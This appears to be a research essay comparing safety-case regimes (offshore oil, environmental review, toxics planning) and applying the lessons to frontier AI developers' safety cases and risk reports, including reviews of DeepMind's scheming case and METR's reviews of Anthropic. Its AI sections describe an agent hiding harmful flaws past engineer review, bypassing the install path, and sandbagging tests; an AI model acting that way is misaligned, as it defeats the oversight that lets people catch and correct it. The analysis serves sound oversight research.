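The Piper Alpha platform disaster in the North Sea began on 6 July 1988, when workers restarted a pump that had been under maintenance and condensate, a flammable liquid that comes up with natural gas, leaked. Until then, British rules had mostly prescribed the equipment and procedures a platform needed. Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp, in *What Difference has the Cullen Report made?*, describe how these rules encouraged a compliance mentality and gave companies little incentive to assess the risks of their own platforms.

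Lord Cullen's public inquiry made 106 recommendations. *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018) lists the first as requiring operators to submit a safety case for each installation. Cullen also wanted the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) to replace the Department of Energy as regulator. The regulations followed in 1992. Companies with existing installations had to submit their cases by 30 November 1993, and two years later it became illegal to operate an installation in British waters unless HSE had accepted its case.

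For HSE to accept its safety case, a company must show that its management system is adequate and that it has reduced the risk from major accidents as far as is reasonably practicable. According to HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), assessors in the first two years usually raised a concern informally, then sent the company an "issue note" with a severity level. The company had to resolve a level 1 issue before HSE would accept the case, and a level 2 issue might prevent acceptance. Lower levels covered requests for information and progress reports. Senior managers made the final decision on the advice of the official in charge of the case. A company could ask HSE's governing body to review a refusal, but none had needed to by March 1995.

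The rule was very effective at getting documents produced. HSE received all 216 safety cases for existing installations by the deadline. The NHS, where a hospital can switch on software without a regulator accepting its safety case, did far worse at producing them.

The reviewers also dealt with the hard parts of the documents. In a limited sample, about 40% of the issue notes concerned hazard analysis and risk assessment, 45% engineering and 15% management systems. The owner of one drilling rig had to redo much of the hazard identification because the risk calculations had fundamental flaws. Another owner could not show that the risks to its crew were tolerable and would not commit to upgrades, so it withdrew the safety case and stopped offering the rig for work in Britain. The operator of a floating production platform replaced six mooring lines.

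Such changes were the exception. In the same sample, about 10% of the notes led to a tangible safety improvement, 45% led the company to clarify its argument, and 45% ended when the company sent more information. HSE suggests that the indirect effect of its reviews may have been at least as great, because companies that expect a thorough review work more carefully before they submit. One manager told researchers that the regulations "forced us to go back to first principles". HSE's suggestion is plausible, but nobody can count the faults that companies fixed in anticipation of a review.

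HSE also tried to estimate the effect on risk. Using 13 safety cases that contained enough figures, it compared each company's estimates of the risk before and after its planned improvements. Expected deaths across the 13 installations fell about 70%, from 4 a year to 1.19. But these were the companies' own predictions, and three old platforms accounted for 82% of the reduction. HSE acknowledges that other laws, commercial motives and the shock of the disaster probably contributed. When researchers interviewed 21 companies, nine said the regulations had directly influenced their safety management systems, and ten of the other twelve gave more credit to Cullen's report.

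Later data on leaks are more objective. Acheampong and colleagues studied oil and gas leaks between 1995 and 2011 and found a significant decline after adjusting for factors including the age, type and location of installations. Energy Voice, a trade news site, gives the average fall as 3.2% a year, which would compound to about 40% over the period. Leaks are a good measure because a leak started the Piper Alpha fire. However, the study's data begin after the regime did, which rules out a before-and-after comparison, and better technology could have produced the same trend under the old rules.

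HSE put the cost of complying with the safety case regulations at £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*, the wider reforms after Piper Alpha cost £2.3 billion to £2.6 billion, about 80% of which went on hardware. HSE had forecast benefits of £2.6 billion to £4.6 billion over 15 years, but by 1995 the companies could quantify very little of this. Ali (2019), in *The Effectiveness of Non-regulated HSE Cases in the Drilling Industry*, wrote that nobody had yet established whether safety cases work.

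Some familiar problems remained. Companies must submit a separate safety case while they are designing a new installation, and HSE complained that some of the first 13 came too late for its comments to make much difference. Detailed submissions were almost inevitably late, because the details emerge as the project develops. The US small-business agency excused its vague privacy assessment on the same grounds. Drilling companies objected to writing separate cases for rigs of identical design. Many companies hired contractors to calculate the risks because they lacked the expertise themselves, and more than one in five offshore workers who answered a survey thought that HSE wrote the safety cases.

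In the same survey, 72% of workers said that the requirement for an accepted case made them more confident that somebody was managing the risks. That is encouraging if the cases were good, but the Nimrod showed that people can feel just as confident about a bad case.

### Reviewers who can only advise

A regulator with a veto needs a large expert staff, and many governments have settled for an outside opinion. In the United States, the Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to comment publicly on other agencies' environmental impact statements. For decades, until October 2018, the EPA also gave each draft two grades. It rated the project's effect on the environment from "lack of objections" to "environmentally unsatisfactory", and rated the document itself as adequate, short of information or inadequate.

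Separate grades are a good idea because they let an agency earn credit for describing serious damage honestly. An agency that proposed a destructive dam and analyzed it well would get a bad grade for the dam and a good one for the analysis. With a single grade, the agency would have a reason to play down the damage.

The grades don't seem to have raised standards over time. Tzoumis and Finegold (2000) analyzed the EPA's ratings from the 1970s to the 1990s and found no improvement in the quality of draft statements. The reviews may still have helped, since an agency could correct a poor draft before publishing the final version. If an agency didn't, the EPA could do little beyond referring the unsatisfactory project to the Council on Environmental Quality, which it seldom did. The EPA still comments on statements but no longer grades them, which makes it harder for outsiders to compare agencies.

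The Netherlands has a more ambitious system, in which an independent commission has reviewed the environmental assessments of complex projects since 1987, using a new panel of specialists for each. A panel on a gas storage site, for example, might include a geologist, an ecologist and an expert on explosions, none of whom has a stake in the project. If the panel finds essential information missing, it can say so before issuing a final opinion, and the developer can write a supplement. The commission publishes its opinion, but the authority deciding on the project can disagree.

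The commission can also advise on the scope of an assessment before anyone writes it, although since 2010 the authorities have mostly been able to choose whether to ask. Early advice is one of the few remedies that directly address narrowing. Adding children to the triage software's safety case is much easier when the scope is a one-page proposal than when the hospital has a finished report on adults.

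Most of the evidence for the Dutch system is the commission's own record of asking for missing information and getting it. This shows the documents changed, but there is no comparison group of similar projects without a review, so it's unclear how much the reviews improved decisions. A review adds some weeks of delay and the specialists' fees. The system depends on the specialists reading the material, which QinetiQ did not do for the Nimrod.

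### Courts

Judges have more power than an advisory panel but usually less expertise. American courts can block a project until the agency corrects its impact statement. Two widely cited studies seem to disagree about how often people ask courts to do this.

*Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden* (Ruple and Race, 2020) counted 1,499 lawsuits under the National Environmental Policy Act between 2001 and 2013, or about 115 a year. It estimated that agencies made roughly 51,000 decisions a year under the Act, so about one decision in 450 led to a lawsuit. *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects* (Bennon and Wilson, 2023) checked 355 large projects that completed a full impact statement between 2010 and 2018, and found lawsuits against 100 of them, or 28%.

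| Study | What it divides by | What it counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruple and Race | All decisions under the Act | Lawsuits filed | 0.22% |
| Ruple and Race | Final impact statements | Court rulings on whether the statement was adequate | 16.1% |
| Bennon and Wilson | Large energy and transport projects with a full statement | Projects with any lawsuit during development | 28% |

Most of the difference comes from the denominator. Nearly all decisions under the Act are categorical exclusions, and people rarely sue over routine actions such as repairing a fence. Among final impact statements alone, Ruple and Race found that 16.1% had led to a ruling on whether the statement was adequate. That figure leaves out cases that the parties settled or dropped, which Bennon and Wilson include. They also chose the kinds of project that people are most likely to fight, and 11 of their 100 projects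 faced lawsuits only under other laws.

The low figure is the right measure of how much of the government's work ends up in court, but the high one is more relevant to an official about to write the impact statement for a pipeline.

It is harder to tell whether the threat of a lawsuit makes the analysis better. Ruple and Race noticed that agencies tended to face fewer lawsuits when they took longer over their statements. The Federal Highway Administration took a median of 6.9 years and faced about a third of the lawsuits expected from its share of statements, while the Forest Service took 2.9 years and faced 40% more than expected. But the comparison covers only eight agencies, the relationship was not statistically significant (p = 0.21), and the Fish and Wildlife Service had the highest lawsuit rate despite taking longer than average.

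Bennon and Wilson found a similar contrast between types of project. Solar projects spent an average of 2.4 years in review and 64% faced a lawsuit, while new highways spent an average of 9.6 years and 26% faced one. Their explanation is that public highway agencies can keep revising a study until it seems safe from lawsuits, whereas private investors in a solar farm would rather risk a lawsuit than wait. Neither study measured the quality of the impact statements, so the extra years may have gone into better analysis or just into adding defensive material.

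Court verdicts are also an imperfect measure of a statement's quality. Between 2005 and 2013, courts found 6.9% of final statements inadequate. In *Presidential and Judicial Politics in Environmental Litigation*, Adelman and Glicksman found that plaintiffs in the district courts were 2.8 times more likely to win under President George W. Bush than under President Obama, and almost twice as likely to win before a judge appointed by a Democratic president. Some of the first difference may reflect worse statements under Bush, but the second suggests that an agency's chances depend partly on which judge hears the case.

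Judges may now be less demanding, because the Supreme Court told them in May 2025 to defer more to agencies. Danko, Hernandez and Wagner's *Recent NEPA Case Law (2025)* reports that agencies won 22 of the 32 substantive appeals that year, lost three and had mixed results in six. Plaintiffs won something in 28% of the appeals. Environmental groups won 27% of theirs between 2001 and 2015, so on this rough comparison little had changed yet.

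The median lawsuit takes 23 months, and agencies and developers also spend money to avoid being sued. Bennon and Wilson cite the Big Dig, a highway tunnel project in Boston, whose planners signed more than 1,500 agreements to reduce or compensate for its effects. Those agreements made up half the project's cost. Some of the money presumably bought real improvements for the neighbours, but it went to the groups that could sue, who were not necessarily the people facing the most harm.

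### Public comments

People who live near a project often know things that its consultants don't, such as which road floods in March. They can point these things out during the draft impact statement's comment period, which is typically 45 days. Researchers disagree about whether these comments change anything.

*How Does Stakeholder Involvement Affect Environmental Impact Assessment?* (Ulibarri, Scott and Pérez Figueroa, 2019) examines 27 water and energy projects in California. The researchers trained a neural network to sort sentences into seven subjects, including water, habitat and climate change, then measured how much of the draft, the comments and the final statement dealt with each. The public's concerns often differed from the agency's, but the final statements gave each subject nearly the same share of the text as the drafts had, with no statistically significant shift towards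 the public's concerns.

A 2025 analysis, *Quantifying the substantive influence of public comment*, reached a much more favourable conclusion from 108 impact statements spanning 22 years. Comments led to substantive changes in the decision in 62% of cases. Agencies changed their plans for mitigating the damage in 42%, and in 11% they chose an entirely new preferred alternative.

The two results are compatible. If a resident points out that an access road would cross a spawning stream, the agency can move the road and change two sentences. That would count as a success in the 2025 analysis, but Ulibarri and colleagues would not detect it. They acknowledge that an agency could even reverse its conclusion about an endangered species without changing the number of words. They also point out that agencies consult people before writing the draft, so their method misses any influence the public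 has at that stage.

The favourable figures may somewhat overstate the public's influence, because agencies have good reason to credit the public when they change their plans, whatever the real cause. Ulibarri and colleagues cite Eckerd (2014), who found that more than half of comments received only minimal acknowledgement and that organized groups were more likely than individual residents to get a substantive reply. Still, changing two-fifths of the mitigation plans is a lot for a procedure that takes about six weeks. At least four agencies have nevertheless cut back comment periods and narrowed their reviews, according to E&E News' *Interior’s NEPA changes largely cut public out of permitting process*.

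### A duty to plan

A government can also require the analysis and leave the decision to the company. Massachusetts did this in its Toxics Use Reduction Act of 1989. A factory that uses more than a set amount of a listed chemical must write a plan that explains why it uses the chemical, how much ends up as waste, what this costs and what it could do instead. A state-certified planner must approve the plan. The factory must update it every two years but doesn't have to carry out any of it.

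Suppose a metalworking shop cleans its parts with a toxic solvent. The manager knows the price of the solvent but has never added up the cost of ventilation, disposal and insurance. To complete the plan, the manager has to add up these costs, and may find that a water-based cleaner would pay for itself in two years. The law works on companies that would act on this information but never had a reason to collect it. It does nothing about a risk that falls entirely on the neighbours, because an accurate total of the company's own costs would then favour the solvent.

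Fourteen states adopted similar planning laws. *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (Bennear 2007) compared more than 31,000 manufacturing plants in states with and without such a law. Plants that had to plan cut their reported releases of toxic chemicals by about 30% more than the others. This is some of the strongest evidence for any of the remedies, because the study has a comparison group and measures pollution rather than paperwork.

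The benefit lasted about six years, after which Bennear could no longer detect it. Companies may have used up the cheap improvements, or planning may have become a routine of changing the date on the old plan. The first explanation would mean that the law had achieved its purpose, but the second would not. In 2006 Massachusetts changed its law so that companies that had completed several rounds of planning could plan energy or water savings instead.

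The size of the benefit is also uncertain. Companies report their releases only if they use more than a threshold amount of a chemical, so a plant that drops just below the threshold seems to have cut its releases to zero. In a later paper, Bennear estimated that this effect could account for up to 40% of the apparent decline in Massachusetts. However, a 1997 evaluation for the state found that companies had saved somewhat more than they spent on complying, not counting any health benefits.

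### Prompts while the work is going on

The easiest remedy is to ask for the difficult section while the developer is doing the work it describes. *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2023) introduces DocML, a tool for people who develop AI models. It adds a panel beside the developer's code that shows the sections of a model card, marks any that are missing and links each section to the relevant code. The developer therefore sees a question about limitations while choosing the training data, rather than weeks later on an upload page.

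In a small laboratory experiment, people who had the tool wrote more complete documentation than those who didn't, including on ethical questions, which developers usually skip. But participants in a laboratory know that somebody will read what they write, while a hobbyist at home can close the tool's panel. A longer ethics section also may not be more accurate.

Hugging Face's template is also a kind of prompt, but developers mostly left its placeholder text on risks unchanged. Timing may explain the difference from DocML. The difference may also arise because the template let people publish a card that looked finished, while DocML kept showing them that it wasn't. A website could easily test a warning about unfinished sections on a large scale.

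### Existence and content

The most reliable way to get the document written is to ban operating without it. Offshore companies met their deadline because missing it would have meant stopping oil production. The ban alone doesn't make anybody think harder, though, and an inspector who only checked that a safety case had arrived would have accepted the drilling rig's case despite its flawed risk calculations. The calculations improved because someone at HSE understood them and could send them back. Dutch panels can do much the same without a veto, as long as the deciding authority listens to them. Homeland Security's assessment of its border-control chips also benefited from having an independent privacy official.

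Lawsuits mainly ensure that a statement exists and mentions every topic. They probably improve some of the analysis too, but neither of the large studies can show this, and lawsuits take more time than any other remedy here. Public comments improve a project more than they improve its analysis. Prompts help people fill in empty sections, but there is little evidence so far about whether what they write is correct.

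Experience with the planning laws suggests that preparing the document may matter more than the document itself. Hansen and colleagues (2013), cited by Ulibarri and colleagues, found that an impact statement had little effect on the final decision, but the working group that prepared it did influence the outcome. A company that buys its hazard analysis from a consultant can get a good document and miss this benefit, because the people who run the plant never debate the hazards. That is a reason to care who does the analysis as well as who checks it, as Haddon-Cave did for military aircraft.

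## How complete are the safety cases and risk reports of frontier AI developers?

Frontier developers write their own safety cases and risk reports, so the people who build the models also have to think about what could go wrong. But no American or European regulator has to accept these documents before a developer releases a model, whereas HSE must accept an oil company's safety case before the company operates a platform. The quality of developers' documents therefore depends mostly on what the developers promise and on the few outsiders who check.

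### The parts of a safety argument

A safety case supports a claim with an argument, evidence and assumptions. A good one also addresses its defeaters, which are specific reasons a claim or a step in the argument might be false.

Suppose a company wants an AI agent to write changes to its payment software, with an engineer approving each change, but worries that the agent might hide a harmful flaw in one. As a test, staff tell the agent to hide flaws in 200 changes, and the engineers catch all 200.

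| Part | Example | What takes judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The agent is very unlikely to get a harmful change into the live software | What counts as harmful, and how unlikely is enough |
| Argument | Every change has to get past an engineer, and the agent can't hide a flaw well enough | Whether the agent has another route, such as altering the program that installs the changes |
| Evidence | The engineers caught all 200 flaws | Whether the test resembles ordinary work |
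| Assumption | The agent did its best to hide the flaws | Whether it held back |
| Defeater | The engineers knew about the test and looked harder than usual | Whether this doubt could change the conclusion |

Only the arithmetic needs no judgment. If the engineers miss a proportion *p* of hidden flaws, the chance that they catch all 200 is (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰. This is 5% when *p* is about 1.5%, so the test rules out a higher miss rate with 95% confidence. Someone still has to decide whether a 1.5% miss rate is acceptable, which depends on how often the agent would try. If the agent was sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), the 1.5% figure can't be relied on.

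### What the developers promise

The version of Anthropic's policy in force since July 2026 requires regular risk reports and sets a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic meets this threshold if it observes or expects improvement in its models' abilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause.

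The policy commits less firmly to outside review. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic will "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive, public reviews of its risk reports. The trust that oversees Anthropic can also request a review, but Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that the trust had not done so for the August 2026 report.

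The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. When a model reaches one, the company reviews a safety case before releasing it. For models that are very good at AI research, the company also reviews a safety case before its own staff use them on a large scale. The framework is less definite about misalignment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes a passage in which the company calls its misalignment levels "exploratory" and declines to set criteria for accepting the risk.

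In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it meets California's SB 53 and the European Union's rules, though it still treats its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation (OpenAI, 2026). The new framework requires OpenAI to document why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This is a good requirement because an author who has to name those conditions can't easily write a claim that nothing could disprove. OpenAI has also treated models as having crossed a danger threshold when it could not rule this out.

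Other parts of the framework are looser. The decision on whether a model has crossed a threshold rests on a "holistic judgment". The risk tiers for loss of control are exploratory, except those for self-improving models, and harmful manipulation, such as election interference, has no tiers. OpenAI "may" seek input from outside experts, though in practice it seems to do more than this wording requires. The Future of Life Institute's panel ranked it first for risk assessment in summer 2026, partly because of its varied outside testing.

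In September 2026, OpenAI still described safety cases as a goal. By 18 November, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, it had introduced them, along with one review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release. Two days earlier, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* had named four outside organizations that would examine OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

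A developer that signs the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must also send the EU's AI Office a model report before putting a model on the European market. The report documents the risk assessment and explains why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. For its most capable models, OpenAI promises to decide every six months whether the report needs an update. It will not consider an update necessary if the model's abilities have not materially changed, if the model is similarly safe or safer, or if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model within a month. The last exception avoids pointless work, but if the new release is delayed, the old report stays out of date.

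American developers will soon have auditors too. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The deadline implements a voluntary accord from September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies may have to choose auditors before anyone has decided what the auditors should check.

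### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

Stelling and colleagues, of the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the safety frameworks that twelve developers published after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. A framework is a company's standing policy on catastrophic risks, so the scores measure promises rather than finished safety cases or risk reports. The team adapted 65 criteria from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and scored each company from 0% to 100% on every criterion. Firm commitments scored higher than statements that a company "may consider" something. One researcher proposed each of the 780 scores, and at least two others reviewed it.

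The team checked whether a commitment existed, not how good it was. So a company could score well for a danger threshold set far too high, and a company that does more than it promises would score too low. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The team scored Anthropic on its May 2025 policy, which the company has since replaced.

Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. The last column below shows the score a company would get if it copied the best practice among the twelve companies on each criterion.

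| Dimension | Median | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification (which risks exist, and how they could lead to harm) | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation (how much risk is too much, and how to measure it) | 17% | 28% |
| Risk governance (who decides, and who checks) | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment (security and other safeguards) | 21% | 54% |
| Overall | 18% | 51% |

Risk identification, which includes risk modelling, has the lowest median, as the claim about judgment predicts, but only by one percentage point, and all four medians are close together. The dimensions differ much more in the last column. Some companies have good rules on who makes decisions, but even the best practices combined score poorly on setting acceptable levels of risk.

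Setting a risk tolerance was among the weakest criteria. Every company scored below 25%, and none defined a tolerance that combined severity with probability. OpenAI, for example, defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not state what probability of such harm it would accept. No company scored above 10% for looking for kinds of risk that were not already on its list. Scores for risk modelling varied more. Meta scored 41% for describing how each catastrophe might come about, and the lowest score was 4%.

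But the companies also left out things that take no judgment about harm. The median score for having an executive risk officer was 0%, and seven of the twelve companies scored 0% for internal audit. xAI published the best risk model in the group, a five-step account of how someone could use AI to develop a biological or chemical weapon, but on the easier task of describing its security, it stated only that it had "appropriate information security standards".

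Eight of the twelve developers had a lower average score for risk identification and analysis than for risk treatment and governance. The other four, Meta, Google DeepMind, xAI and Magic, scored lower on treatment and governance. The difficulty of judging risks can't explain the scores of those four, or the missing risk officers. A reluctance to be bound by commitments might explain more of the pattern, because a risk officer and a numerical risk tolerance would each give somebody grounds to stop a release.

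### An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case on scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developers did not intend. Its main claim is that Gemini 2.5 Pro isn't capable of causing severe harm in this way. The argument is that a model would need both the stealth of a top human and at least basic situational awareness, which is an understanding of what it is and its circumstances. If so, lacking either one is enough to make it safe. The evidence is a set of tests on which the model did poorly.

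Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) checked this argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* using Assurance 2.0, a method from safety engineering. The goal is a case with no remaining credible doubt that could change the conclusion. Reviewers search every step for defeaters, then write "counter-cases", structured arguments that the system is not safe enough. Six people each spent about a day a week on this for three months.

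The reviewers worked from the published paper, Google DeepMind's framework and the model card. Google DeepMind clarified the main claim before they began and could comment on a draft near the end, but the reviewers did not see any internal hazard analysis or detailed description of how the company used the model.

Many of the reviewers' findings concerned the safety case's scope. The case did not define "severe harm", and Google DeepMind had written elsewhere that society should decide which harms are severe. The reviewers therefore had to define it themselves, as a single incident causing losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. They could not tell whether the case covered a person misusing a scheming model, or whether "the model" included the tools and long-term memory that staff might give it. The case applied to "internal deployment", which could mean use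 by one research team or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, including those who run Search, Android and Gmail.

The reviewers then challenged the hard part of the document, the claim that a model would need exceptional stealth to do severe harm. The rest of the argument depends on this claim. Google DeepMind had reasoned that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm unless they are very good at hiding what they do. It labelled its support for this as "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph asserting that oversight of employees had worked in the past.

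The reviewers found two counterexamples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In August 2012 a coding mistake at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. CrowdStrike is the better example, since Knight Capital's loss falls well short of the reviewers' $1 billion limit. Both cases show that one bad change can get through ordinary checks and do enormous damage. They were accidents in which nobody was hiding anything, so they don't show how often a deliberate saboteur would succeed.

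The reviewers found moderate support for the narrow claim that the model did badly on the test tasks, but weak support for the claim that it lacks the abilities in real use. Google DeepMind had not proved that the model wasn't sandbagging. To its credit, it listed some defeaters itself, but it did not estimate how much risk they left or explain why that risk was acceptable.

The review may be harsher than the safety case deserves. Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or written it as a research exercise, and they judged it by the stricter standard. They praised it as more explicit than most public justifications for releasing a frontier model, and attributed its gaps to the state of the field. The main text of their paper includes no reply from the company.

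### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has had far better access to Anthropic's reports. For a pilot review in October 2025, METR (2025) read redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on whether Anthropic's models might sabotage the company's work, and obtained more evidence in writing and in conversation. It judged the redactions justified on balance. Anthropic acknowledged that some points became clear only because of METR's questions, and that the review sped up some changes in its practices.

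METR (2026) did the same in March for the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, and in May METR (2026) reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report. Both times METR published two versions of its review, the second to cover changes Anthropic was making to its report. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, for the March review METR also saw five passages missing from the public report and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

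Two reviews of the August 2026 risk report followed. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the section on misalignment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They had only the internal version of the report to work from. Anthropic had the right to veto their review or cut any part of it, but cut nothing.

The second review was much more thorough. METR compared the public section on automated research with a private version and with extensive internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold by then.

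*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions. Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

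A year's worth of progress takes about three days longer at a factor of 1.97 than at a factor of two, and no estimate of this kind is accurate enough to tell the two apart. The public statement was therefore consistent with the company's best guess, but it left out the doubt that mattered most to anyone watching the threshold. Anthropic had made the difficult judgment with some care, but in a document that the public could not read.

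METR also published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI. Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of that evidence was open to several interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about what it meant.

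Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, since describing how one company doubled its speed could help others do the same before anyone is ready. Withholding that information also makes commercial sense, and outsiders can't tell which motive mattered more. METR was at least free to disclose the redactions and describe in general terms the important evidence it had to leave out. Its earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had needed hardly any such warnings.

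Anthropic's position changed in early November, when it stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra of METR, giving a personal opinion without having seen the unredacted report, thought Anthropic had already crossed it. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than what it had observed from current ones. Under the policy, an expectation is enough for the threshold to apply, but relying on one means that Anthropic has not conceded that its August statement was wrong.

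### Which forms of avoidance are visible

Vagueness is the easiest flaw to find in these documents. Most of the twelve frameworks set their danger thresholds in terms such as "meaningful uplift" without specifying how much help to an attacker would be meaningful. xAI's draft framework had specific thresholds, but Stelling and colleagues point out that the final version of August 2025 left them out. A month earlier, the company had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds in tests of cyberattack skills. The timing looks bad, though xAI may have dropped the thresholds for reasons unrelated to those results.

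The leading developers make some claims that are specific enough to be proved false. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a threshold for models that achieve a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic also uses a numerical threshold, a factor of two. METR could challenge the August report because the threshold was a number, whereas a phrase like "substantial acceleration" would have left little to argue about.

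Developers also narrow the range of risks they cover, and sometimes they explain why. Cohere excludes the risk of models acting autonomously because it considers research on that risk too immature. This is a weak reason, because a danger can be large even when the evidence about it is poor. OpenAI has a better reason for its limited work on nuclear weapons, saying that nobody can study them fully outside a classified setting. Most of the twelve companies don't explain why they leave risks out, which is worse because a reader can't tell whether anybody considered them.

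Deferral is harder to judge. Six companies that had promised a framework at Seoul, including Mistral and Zhipu, had not published one by the time of SaferAI's study. When a document exists, its publication date doesn't show when the company finished it. Reviews can also be late. METR's verdict on Anthropic's models of 15 July came out nearly four months later. If the models were improving twice as fast as before, they made about eight months' worth of progress at the old rate during that delay.

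Any developer with a threshold can do less analysis of a model by judging it to be below the threshold. This has already gone wrong, with system cards published late or not at all. But Anthropic and OpenAI have both sometimes taken precautions for a model they could not confidently place below a threshold. Outsiders can seldom check these decisions from public documents. METR could question Anthropic's only because it had seen the private data, and the public still can't repeat its analysis.

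Nobody seems to have found templating in developers' safety cases, but too few are public to compare their text as researchers did with pipeline assessments. The developers' frameworks differ a great deal. Amazon spends nearly three pages on security, while Naver describes no security measures. Copying may become more common as safety cases become routine, since Assurance 2.0 allows for a library of reusable standard arguments.

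Even a reviewer who can read every document may not learn whether the people who approved the release understood the risks. Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers look for evidence that they did, since a company can treat a safety case as just another deliverable. Barrett and colleagues could not check this themselves because they were working from a published paper. The four organizations now working inside OpenAI may have a better chance, because the company's protocol for them includes discussions with employees.

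## How could a frontier AI safety case be designed so that its hardest part gets done?

If a safety case never mentions a danger, even the outside assessors now working inside OpenAI can learn little about that danger from it. A company or regulator could make such gaps less likely with rules on what a safety case must contain, when the developer writes it and who can change its scope. The table lists one rule for each form of avoidance. Researchers have published the proposals in the middle column. The additions in the last column are inferences from the evidence on other safety documents, and nobody seems to have tested them on a frontier model.

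| Form of avoidance | Published proposal | Inferred addition |
|---|---|---|
| Screening out | No release until a safety case passes review (Buhl and colleagues) | An outsider confirms every exemption |
| Deferral | Start the case before training and update it after release (Buhl and colleagues) | The developer lodges a dated copy before each decision |
| Templating | Templates for common arguments (Buhl and colleagues) | Templates fix only the structure, and reviewers compare successive cases |
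| Narrowing | Reviewers do their own analysis of routes to harm (Barrett and colleagues) | Reviewers can add hazards that the developer must answer |
| Vagueness | Numerical thresholds, and indicators to track after release (Buhl and colleagues) | Claims carry forecasts that somebody scores later |

### Exemptions, dates, templates and scope

Buhl and colleagues want developers to commit to not releasing any future generation of models until a safety case has passed internal review. The reviewers start by assuming the system is unsafe, so a missing case counts against release. A developer could still ask to skip the case for a minor update, but someone outside the company would have to agree. The request could be a single page that names the earlier case covering the new model and gives test results for both the earlier and new models. Readers had no such page when OpenAI released GPT-4.1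 without a system card. An outsider could check every exemption because a frontier developer releases few models, whereas federal agencies use so many categorical exclusions that an outsider could check only a sample.

To prevent deferral, Buhl and colleagues propose that developers sketch the safety argument while planning a training run, when they can still change the data or add safeguards. Developers could also prove the date of each version by lodging it with an outside body before making the decision it informs, though this step is inferred and not part of their proposal. If the text is secret, the company could instead lodge a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters a word. A reviewer who later sees the full case can recalculate the code and confirm that the same text existed on that date. With such a record, outsiders could have checked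 whether Google finished its written analysis of Gemini 2.5 Pro before releasing the model. However, a hash can't show that anyone read the analysis before making the decision.

A case also needs an expiry condition. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompts and supporting software, and requires a new case once the model improves by more than that. Barrett and colleagues wanted Google DeepMind to explain what behaviour would invalidate its case. Situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth also make a product more useful, so the company would be working to improve abilities that its safety case assumed the model lacked.

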